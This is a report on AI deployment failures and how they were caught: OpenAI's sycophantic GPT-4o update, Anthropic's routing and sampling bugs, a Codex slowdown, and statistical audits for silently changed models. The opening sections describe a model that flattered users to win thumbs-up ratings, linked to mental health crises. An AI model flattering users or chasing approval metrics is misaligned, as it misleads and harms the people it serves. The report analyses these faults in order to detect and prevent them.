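| Friday 25 April | The rollout finishes, and Altman announces improved "intelligence and personality" |
| 26–27 April | Users complain of absurd flattery; by Sunday, OpenAI decides to withdraw HH |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
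| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback to GG, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its longer explanation |

The rollback restored GG, which was also flawed. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, as seems likely, its baseline was already sycophantic. A company that compares each version only with the last one can miss a fault that grows over several releases. Running a fixed set of probes and comparing the answers with those stored a year earlier would show the total change.

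There had been signs in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died. These cases don't measure the effect of HH, which was in use for only a few days of the period the reporting covers.

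### Should OpenAI have waited?

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. Testers who dislike a new personality may just be used to the old one, and judging their reliability fairly would also require counting the times they objected to an update that turned out fine.

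Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. In 100 updates, they would object to eight bad ones and 36 good ones, so their objections would be right only 18% of the time. Delaying the updates they objected to would still be worthwhile if a bad release did more than 4.5 times as much damage as an unnecessary delay. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident. A bad release seems easily capable of doing that much more damage than a delay of a week or so. The case for abandoning the update is weaker, since that would also have meant giving up its improvements.

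OpenAI should not have given the A/B results much weight against the testers' judgment. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Flattery can improve all three, so a sycophantic model was at least as likely to win as a sound one. OpenAI had also just trained the model on thumbs-up data, so it could expect more thumbs-ups whether or not the answers were better. The offline evaluations couldn't show whether the testers were right either, because none was designed to track sycophancy.

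Given what it knew at the time, OpenAI should probably have held the update for a few days to check whether the testers' unease was justified. Staff could have given the old and new versions the same weak business plans, mistaken claims and angry messages, and asked reviewers who didn't know which version was which to mark unearned praise. About 60 answers from each version would have been enough to detect a rise in such praise from 10% to 30% of answers. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

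The strength of this case depends on what the testers reported, which is disputed. OpenAI knew exactly what to test if they had already named sycophancy, but if they said only that the model felt off, somebody would first have had to collect examples and work out what they had in common.

### What followed the promises

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. Before some releases, it would offer an "alpha" version to users who wanted to give feedback. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI had promised to give long-term satisfaction much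 more weight when using feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests and saw an urgent need to speed up that work. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Stanford psychiatrists working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

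OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Growth in daily use is close to the measure on which HH had done so well, though the goal doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise.

OpenAI has also searched live conversations for faults that its tests don't cover. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used judge models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then to work out whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. The conversations came from users whose settings allowed this use. Those with worsening moods were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. The judges also found known differences between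 models, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone, without being told what to expect. This method would probably be weak at finding sycophancy, because it starts with unhappy users and flattery tends to please people. HH's A/B testers, for example, had liked it.

Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records including those on sycophancy and user retention. Eight states filed lawsuits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the complaints accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's 2025 account instead describes a mistake in training and review. The testers'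 notes on HH and any written reasons for overruling the testers would help show which description is right.

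## August to October 2025: Two investigations of user complaints

OpenAI knew which day it had released the sycophantic GPT-4o, so it could go back to the previous version as soon as it accepted the complaints. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining about models whose names had stayed the same, and the company had to find out whether anything had changed. OpenAI faced the same question that autumn about Codex, its coding agent. Anthropic found three faults in the systems that run its models. OpenAI found several small problems but no large one, and an outside developer later found a fault that OpenAI had missed.

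### Requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's apps and API, or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, describes faults that affected different models on different dates.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Amazon's and Google's services |
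|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | Slightly affected |
| Out-of-place tokens in the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4; Sonnet 4 | 25–28 August; 25 August to 2 September | Unaffected |
| Software dropped the most likely token | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; Haiku 3.5 fixed on 4 September, Opus 3 on 12 September | Unaffected |

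On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which engineers had set up for a forthcoming version able to read a million tokens at once. The error initially affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to *load balancing*, which spreads work across servers. The change unintentionally sent more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

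These figures count all misrouted requests, whether or not the answers were worse. Anthropic didn't publish the share that got a worse answer, or explain why servers prepared for long inputs did badly on short ones.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can reach that many people because coding agents make so many requests. If each request independently has a probability p of going astray, someone who makes n requests meets the fault at least once with probability

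1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.8%, this reaches 30% after about 44 requests. At 16%, two requests are almost enough.

In practice the requests weren't independent, because the routing was "sticky", so that a follow-up message usually went to the same server as the one before it. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 requests, and 0.8% of all the requests go wrong. If the router chooses a server independently for each request, about 550 people are affected at least once, but few of them more than twice. If it keeps each person on one server, eight people have every request go wrong and the other 992 have no problems. Sticky routing can therefore lead some users to call the model unusable while others truthfully say it works fine. Anthropic's routing was somewhere between these two cases.

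### How the most likely token disappeared

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers behind its own API. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

Anthropic noticed part of this quickly. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a late-August statement in which Anthropic blamed an update to its serving stack for 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. It had already rolled back the update for that model and was doing the same for Opus 4. The dates match those of the out-of-place tokens. If this was the same fault, Anthropic fixed it in the Opus models on 28 August and in Sonnet 4 five days later.

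The hardest fault to find was in the step that chooses each token. Anthropic uses *top-p sampling*, in which the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one of those at random. *Top-k selection* finds the k most probable tokens without sorting the whole vocabulary. Claude's models are spread over tens of chips or more, so even top-k selection involves comparing probabilities held on different chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate version, which could make mistakes among the least likely candidates. Those mistakes do little harm because the model would rarely have picked those tokens.

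Losing the most likely candidate is much worse. Suppose each first move of Hydari and Iqbal's refund agent is a single token, and the most likely one, looking up the order, is deleted. At the middle temperature, the agent then never looks up the order first, and it escalates 56% of the time instead of 20%. Each of these moves is plausible for an agent, so a single answer would not reveal the fault.

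Anthropic had seen this symptom before. In December 2024, its engineers discovered that the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, when it should always choose that token, and they added a workaround.

Rounding caused the December problem. Claude's models calculated probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps few digits, but the relevant part of a TPU works natively in 32 bits. The *compiler*, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, could save time by doing some of the steps in 32 bits. Two steps that should have used the same number could then end up with slightly different versions of it. In a simplified example with invented figures, one step finds in 32 bits that the highest probability is 0.4012, and the next step keeps only tokens that are at least that probable. But the next step has the probabilities in BF16, where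 the closest value to 0.4012 is about 0.4004. That is below the cut-off, so the software discards the most probable token.

By 11 August 2025, engineers had traced the December problem to this mismatch, which came from a compiler setting that is on by default. They rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and deployed the new code on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). Because this seemed to eliminate the cause, they also removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k that sometimes made its results completely wrong.

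They understandably thought the workaround was redundant, because they had found a real cause of the symptom, but it wasn't the only one. Releasing the new code first and removing the workaround a week or two later would have taken little extra effort, and any trouble that began after the second step would have been easy to trace to the removal.

The bug was also hard to reproduce. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5. It also removed the code from Opus 3, where users' reports fitted the pattern, and from Sonnet 4, where engineers could not reproduce the bug.

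During the investigation, Anthropic found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had once been and switched to it. This fix slightly changed the model's behaviour, because tokens close to the top-p threshold could now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic warned that a few customers might need to adjust their settings.

### Were users right about the busy hours?

Some users believed that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a blog post from 9 September, linked the decline to limits on Claude Code that took effect on 28 August. The blogger suspected either a botched rollout or a deliberate cut in quality to manage load, and demanded change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times.

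Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. That denial covers only deliberate choices. Answers could still have got worse when the servers were busy, because the top-k bug depended on batch size, which depends on traffic. A user who noticed bad answers at certain hours could have been right about the pattern even if the company hadn't caused it on purpose. Anthropic published no hourly figures for that bug, so this remains a possibility.

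Eight days after the blog post, the company published the routing percentages and most of the dates. One of the blogger's complaints, that Opus 4.1 lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words, is still unexplained. The postmortem lists only a few days in August when a known fault affected that model. The blogger may have used it on one of those days, run into an ordinary failure, or hit a fault that nobody found.

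### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements before releasing a change. Engineers also tried the model by hand and released new code to a small canary group first. Users still noticed the faults before the company understood them.

Anthropic says its evaluations failed partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error will often read the error message, correct the line and pass the test. The benchmark then records a success, but a user watching sees a bizarre mistake and loses time. Counting errors along the way would probably have been more sensitive than scoring the final result. The scores were also noisy, and the company acknowledged relying on them too heavily.

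The fault was in how live requests reached the servers, so an evaluation could have detected the misrouting only if its prompts went through the same router. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gave this error as an example of what these evaluations should catch.

Testing the model by hand was unlikely to reveal the fault. An engineer who sent 50 separate prompts, each with a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, would have had about a one in three chance of seeing it. Under sticky routing, 50 prompts in one conversation are closer to a single attempt, with a 0.8% chance. An engineer who did reach a bad server might have attributed the odd answers to chance.

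Anthropic doesn't explain in detail how the canary releases failed. One likely reason is that a canary release stops a bad change only if something the engineers measure gets worse, and their measurements were inadequate. The load-balancing change was also hard to catch because it worked as intended, and the harm came from its interaction with a routing error that was already 24 days old. In a small trial, it would have added only a few misrouted requests.

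Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of that change, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the two. Load balancing decides which server handles a request. That shouldn't affect the answer if the servers are equivalent, and the company had strict standards meant to keep them so. Engineers had also deployed new sampling code and undone a faulty update that week, and either seemed a more likely cause. They saw complaints rising online but had no clear way to match them to particular changes. Matching would have been hard anyway, because three faults with different symptoms looked like one vague decline.

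Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore often knew that something had gone wrong but couldn't open the conversation to reproduce the problem. Willison welcomed the amount of detail in the postmortem and noted that the privacy rules and the mixture of chips had made the work harder.

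Software can detect out-of-place tokens without anyone reading the replies, for example by searching for Thai characters in a reply to an English prompt. Anthropic added a test of this kind to its release process. Misrouted conversations contain no such sign, so to find them engineers needed either examples from users or a record of which server had answered each person who complained.

The public learned all this in instalments. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its status site, listed two bugs as resolved. Three days later the company added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. It thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate the bugs. (Anthropic published another postmortem, on Claude Code, in April 2026.)

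### OpenAI investigates Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a new model for its coding agent Codex, on 15 September 2025. Around then, more users began to complain that Codex was performing worse. Neither the company's main product figures nor its employees' experience supported the complaints, but OpenAI investigated them. It announced a plan on 24 October and published the results a week later in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex team, 2025).

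The investigators first improved the reports they were getting. Codex CLI, which runs in a terminal, already had a feedback command. A new version, released the day after the announcement, asked users to mark a result as good, bad or a bug and to describe it in their own words. Engineers could then trace the reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day, and hoped to have enough to notice if one group of machines accounted for a disproportionate number of them.

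Anthropic could have used this link in August. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to a faulty group of servers, and people on those servers are ten times as likely to complain. That group would then produce seven or eight of every 100 complaints, where an even spread would give fewer than one. The factor of ten is a guess, but even if it were considerably smaller, the excess complaints would stand out within a week or so.

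OpenAI also reduced the ways in which users' systems could differ. All its employees, not just the Codex team, switched to the setup the public used. Engineers removed more than 60 feature flags and were working on removing 80 more. Sixty on/off switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, and nobody can thoroughly test even the few that occur. But if complaints stop after engineers remove 60 flags together, investigators can't tell which one caused them. OpenAI seems to have put a simpler system ahead of a complete explanation, which is sensible when users are waiting.

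The team also looked for signs of faults in how users behaved. It trained models to predict hourly *retention*, meaning whether people kept using Codex, from the language model, the CLI version, the operating system, the time of day, the user's plan, and the servers and hardware involved. If people on one kind of hardware leave more often than the other factors predict, the hardware may be at fault. Such a pattern is weak evidence by itself, since different customers may end up on different machines. But OpenAI also evaluated each type of hardware and found slight problems with some older machines. The retention analysis gave this finding some support, and OpenAI took those machines out of service.

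Finally, a small team spent Monday to Friday proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time. They had to either rule out each cause or fix it.

| What the investigators found | Where it arose | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware performed slightly worse | Serving stack | Removed it |
| Accuracy fell each time Codex condensed a long conversation, and more sessions were doing this | Harness | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
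| After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted a file and created it again | Model and harness | Planned limits on risky edits |
| The model retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | Model | Planned to improve later models |
| Some answers changed language in mid-sentence | Serving stack | Prepared a fix |
| Users had connected more outside tools | Users' own setups | Advised simpler setups |

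The model changed language because of a bug in *constrained sampling*, in which software restricts the model's choice of tokens so that the output fits a required format. The bug produced sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and in one case the output switched from English to Korean partway through a paragraph. OpenAI put the share of affected sessions below 0.25%. The symptom was almost the same as the Thai greeting in Claude's answers, but the cause was different. A check for unexpected alphabets would have flagged both, though engineers would still have had to find each cause separately.

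Engineers put at least as much work into the possible causes they rejected. They reviewed more than 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model. They also compared the exact tokens that different versions of this interface had sent over several months, and found two extra newline characters around the tool descriptions. After further analysis, they concluded that these made no difference. They used evaluations to rule out the web search option and two months of prompt changes. They also ran every version of the CLI since 0.40, and found that one improvement to the editing tool had cut token use by about 10% with no loss of quality.

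Tibo and the Codex team concluded that no single large fault explained a steady decline, and that the complaints came from shifts in behaviour over time and several smaller problems. This seems a fair reading of their findings, although they gave few numbers. They didn't report how much worse the older hardware was, or how much accuracy fell each time a conversation was condensed. They also found that more sessions were condensing their history, which is hard to reconcile with their observation that the number of tokens per session had stayed fairly steady in recent weeks. The two observations may cover different periods.

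In the published results, the investigators don't mention whether the model's weights changed while complaints were rising, although that is a possible cause. When OpenAI opened GPT-5-Codex to API customers on 23 September, it said in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) that it would regularly update the snapshot behind the name. OpenAI would have known from its release records whether the weights had changed, and could have told users in one sentence. For many of them, this was the first question.

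### The fault that an outside developer found

On 8 January 2026, the developer John Zachary Fitch reported that Codex CLI could make other programs run many times more slowly. The fault had been there since about the beginning of October.

When Codex runs a program for the user, that program inherits named settings called *environment variables*. One of them, LD_LIBRARY_PATH on Linux or DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH on a Mac, lists folders where the program looks for shared code, such as a fast mathematics library or the software that operates a GPU. Attackers can misuse these variables to make a program load malicious code. In September 2025, OpenAI added an optional secure mode that deleted every variable whose name began with LD_ or DYLD_. According to a comment in the original code, the official Linux releases ignored such variables anyway, and OpenAI deleted them "just to be sure".

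On 30 September, the engineer Michael Bolin turned the protection on for everyone using a released version. He wrote in OpenAI's *Commit graph*, the log of changes to Codex, that he saw no advantage in leaving it optional. But the programs that Codex started lost the variables too. A program that couldn't find its fast library usually kept running, but with a slower library or on the main processor instead of the GPU.

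In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch timed one calculation at about 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, an 11.3-fold difference. Fitch also gives a slowdown of 100 to 300 times for work that should have run on a GPU, but provides no timings to support it.

OpenAI's records confirm the cause. Within about a day of the report, Bolin wrote OpenAI's fix, which removed the protection from Codex CLI. He cited an earlier user's issue as well as Fitch's, and noted that OpenAI had added the protection as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. In the *Codex changelog* for version 0.80.0, OpenAI describes slowdowns of more than tenfold and thanks Fitch for the investigation.

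Finding this fault doesn't overturn OpenAI's October conclusion. Complaints had begun to rise around 15 September, two weeks before the change, and the fault affected only people whose software depended on those variables. It also slowed the tools down without making the model's answers worse. (Fitch writes in a longer version of the account that OpenAI's team investigated for weeks. By OpenAI's account, the squad worked for one.)

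It may nevertheless have contributed to the investigators' finding that Codex was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. They attributed this to the model's persistence, but a calculation that suddenly takes eleven times as long would produce the same pattern. Although nobody has published evidence that any of those sessions involved missing libraries, the possibility was a reason to check how long the users' own programs were taking.

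### Which method could have found which fault

Most of OpenAI's methods could not detect the January fault because it occurred on the user's computer. Complaints about it would have been spread evenly over OpenAI's servers, so linking them to hardware would have revealed nothing. The evaluations of different CLI versions covered the period when the fault appeared, but would have caught it only if the test machines depended on the deleted variables. Development builds skipped the protection that deleted these variables, so moving employees to the public setup gave them a chance to encounter the fault. They would still have needed a machine with affected software, and would have had to notice that a calculation was slow.

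| Method | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks before release | A fault that lowers the final score on the test machines | Misrouting, and mistakes that the model corrects |
| Evaluations through the live system | Misrouting, given enough runs | Faults that depend on the user's computer |
| Feedback linked to hardware | A bad group of servers | Faults spread evenly over all servers, or that nobody reports |
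| Retention model | A recorded difference that goes with people leaving | Any cause that the company doesn't record |
| Staff on the public setup | Problems that ordinary work triggers | Faults that need unusual software or projects |
| Removing feature flags | Little directly, but fewer possible causes remain | Which of the removed flags was to blame |
| Testing hypotheses one by one | Any cause that someone thinks of and can test | Causes that nobody suggests |

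Linking feedback to hardware would have helped more with the misrouting than with Anthropic's other faults, since all the affected requests went to one type of server. It could also have shown that the dropped tokens came from TPUs, but not why the same TPU answered the next request correctly. To explain that, engineers needed the batch size and a small program that reproduced the bug. They eventually sent the program to the compiler's developers.

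Knowing the affected code well didn't guarantee noticing the Codex fault either. On 8 December, a month before Fitch's report, Bolin (2025) fixed a crash in the same start-up code, which failed if a variable contained certain accented characters. He could reproduce the crash in a release build but not in a development build, and he traced it to the code that deleted the variables. But his task was to stop the crash, and the deletion was working as he had intended.

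On 29 September, the day before OpenAI turned the protection on for everyone, it added an option to Codex that could have recorded the slowdown. The option exported OpenTelemetry events, including the duration of every tool call, but was off by default. OpenAI's changelog lists both changes under version 0.44.0, although Fitch dates the fault to the previous version. In either case, a user who turned the option on immediately would have had no durations from an earlier release to compare with.

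Fitch's test needed no history. It printed the variables in an ordinary terminal, then ran the same command through Codex, where they were empty.

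## December 2025 to 2026: Statistical tests for a changed model

Fitch found the Codex fault by running one command in two places and comparing the results. But a language model's answers vary from run to run even when the model hasn't changed, so a customer who suspects a provider has changed a model needs a statistical test to rule out chance.

The right test depends on whether the answers come from fixed probes or from live traffic, where users' requests change too.

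### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for fixed prompts that needs only the text of the answers. The customer sends about 25 prompts several times each to two systems, or to one system on two dates. Two answers to the same prompt score a point for every position where they have the same token. The test then compares the similarity within each set of answers with the similarity between the sets:

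distance = average within set A + average within set B − 2 × average between A and B

Suppose two answers from the old model match at an average of 12 of 50 positions, two answers from the new model match at 14, and an answer from the old model matches one from the new model at 9. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. Gao and colleagues compared the original model with itself 1,000 times to find out how large the distance can get by chance.

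With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model altered by quantisation or by watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 *endpoints* (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address) that served Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

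A large distance doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how far apart their accuracies were. Some of the most distant pairs had almost the same accuracy because both endpoints failed nearly every problem, but in different ways.

Each of these audits cost less than a dollar. That is cheap for a single check, but expensive for hourly checks on many models.

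### One letter in, one token out

In December 2025, Chauvin and colleagues proposed a much cheaper test, *log-probability tracking*. Some providers return each token along with the logarithms of the model's highest probabilities, usually for five to 20 candidate tokens. These numbers contain far more information than the chosen token alone.

The customer sends the letter "x" N times before the suspected change and N times after it, asking for a single token of output each time. For every candidate token i, the customer averages the log probability in each set, which gives a(i) before and b(i) after. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the customer uses the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. The test statistic is the average gap across all n tokens:

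S = (1/n) × Σ |a(i) − b(i)|

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before, and −0.56, −1.11 and −3.15 after. The gaps are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.15, so S = 0.10.

A *permutation test* shows whether chance could produce such a gap. The customer pools all 2N replies, splits them at random into two new groups of N, and calculates S again. If the model hasn't changed, the real split is equivalent to a random one. If only four of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.10 or more, the p-value is 0.004, and the customer can conclude that something has changed.

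Chauvin and colleagues measured how small a change the test could detect by making 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They fine-tuned some, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that comparing the original with an altered model produces a higher test statistic than comparing the original with itself. A test that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect test scores 1.

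| Method | What the customer sends | AUC | Cost per year, hourly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Benchmark accuracy | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one reply per prompt per hour. The tests in the table compared ten earlier replies with ten new ones, so a customer sampling at this rate would need about ten hours to collect the new replies.

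Log-probability tracking's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because their plausible ranges overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). The difference in cost is much more convincing. Model equality testing did badly partly because many of the changes were tiny. It reliably detected removed weights only when half were gone, while log-probability tracking detected the loss of one weight in 1,024. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and changes the weights much less than ordinary fine-tuning.

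### Thirty-seven unexplained changes

Chauvin and colleagues then used the method on the 189 endpoints they monitored every hour. They did not rely on the p-value there. The endpoints added up to 42.8 years of monitoring, and hourly tests at the 5% level would have produced about 19,000 false alarms over that time.

The field study instead compared each run of 24 hourly replies with the 24 before it. It flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical candidate token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The study would therefore have missed many of the subtle changes that the method could detect in the laboratory.

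Even so, it flagged 37 changes at 29 endpoints run by seven of the ten providers. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because their weights are published. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints triggered an alarm.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some early ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. The 37 changes are therefore clear breaks in the data with unknown causes, and some were probably harmless. At one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

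### When the provider returns only text

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Access can also become more expensive without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect small changes to a model from its output text alone. At temperature zero, most prompts always get the same first token, and a small change to the weights rarely alters it. But for some prompts, two tokens are nearly tied for most likely, and rounding differences decide which one the model returns. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing in the answers.

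Researchers call a prompt whose most likely next tokens are exactly tied a *border input*. They proved that as the temperature approaches zero, a small change to the model becomes undetectable with an ordinary prompt but ever easier to detect with a border input.

To find border inputs, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one first token. The customer then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers to each of the five prompts. Three answers are too few to judge a single prompt, because two equally likely tokens give the same result three times in a row a quarter of the time. But all five prompts would give such repeated results in only about one check in 1,000.

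On a larger version of the same benchmark, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 for about the same price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues used the method to check 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes appears in Together AI's public changelog, which records that on 29 January the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. This is better evidence than the earlier study had, although replacing the whole model is the easiest kind of change to detect.

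A search of 131 endpoints found border inputs at about three-quarters of them. The search failed at two endpoints because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. The method also needs a temperature at or near zero, which customers can't set for a model such as GPT-6 Astra. For some of the newest models, customers probably have to go back to comparing whole answers.

### Changes that one token can't reveal

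A provider could shorten its answers at busy times by making the token that ends an answer slightly more likely. The first token would stay the same, so the two methods that check only the first token would not detect the change. Chauvin and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because most realistic changes affect the whole model.

Anthropic's faults of August 2025 suggest that harmful exceptions do occur. In one, the software discarded the most likely token during sampling. Log probabilities are normally computed before that step, so they could have looked normal, and Anthropic's API didn't return them anyway. A test on the text would have had a better chance of detecting the fault.

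The misrouting would have been hard to detect with any fixed probe. When it affected 0.8% of requests, a customer who sent one probe an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. Averaging that reply with that day's 23 normal ones would have hidden it. At the peak of 16%, about four of a day's 24 replies would have come from the wrong servers, and a sensitive test might have detected this if those servers answered the probe differently.

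### Is it the model the customer paid for?

Some customers suspect a provider of replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one. An audit for this substitution has to ignore harmless differences in software or settings, whereas a change detector should respond to any lasting difference.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a provider could substitute another model without being detected. Classifiers trained on 10,000 answers from each version could not tell a quantised copy from the original. Asking the model to identify itself revealed its family and developer at best, and a system prompt could make it give a false name. Benchmark scores were usually too close to distinguish the versions. Model equality testing could detect quantised copies of the larger models, but did no better than chance when the provider used the copy for only 20% of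 requests.

Log probabilities were the strongest evidence that didn't require special hardware. But Cai and colleagues needed their own copy of the model for comparison, and customers can't get a copy of a proprietary model.

In 2026, several research groups developed audits for resellers and gateways, where the customer can use the official API as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers. One reseller's GPT-5 answers differed statistically from the official model's on both mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the result applies only to the prompts in the sample.

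*KBF* (2026) describes an audit that tests a model on facts at the edge of its knowledge. In the trial, the audit caught all 155 substitutions and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints. With so few genuine endpoints, the result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

These tests carry a serious risk of false accusations. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that tests on text can lead to an honest provider being accused merely because it adds its own system prompt. It instead compares which tools the model calls, since small changes to a prompt rarely affect that choice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of answers comes from another model. The estimate was 4% when a provider had only made a modest change to the temperature and 53% when every answer came from another model, so the method separated the two cases but badly underestimated the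 substitution.

A dishonest provider may also use the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this by first adjusting for differences that affect every answer, such as a changed temperature, and then counting the answers that are still very unlikely to have come from the advertised model.

### Providers can recognise probes

A provider that recognises a test prompt can send it to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues consider this an effective defence against any test with known prompts, and a single-letter prompt sent every hour must be among the easiest to spot. Chauvin and colleagues reply that such tricks could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that getting caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an unannounced update would.

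Providers can also hide a model change from a probe by accident. In 2024, Fireworks AI disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses a stored answer when a new prompt closely resembles an old one. A probe that repeats the same prompt could then keep getting the old model's answer after the model had changed.

As a precaution, testers can write several hundred ordinary-looking prompts, collect reference answers to all of them, and send a random few each day. This costs more than repeating one letter, but the probes are harder to recognise and less likely to hit a cache.

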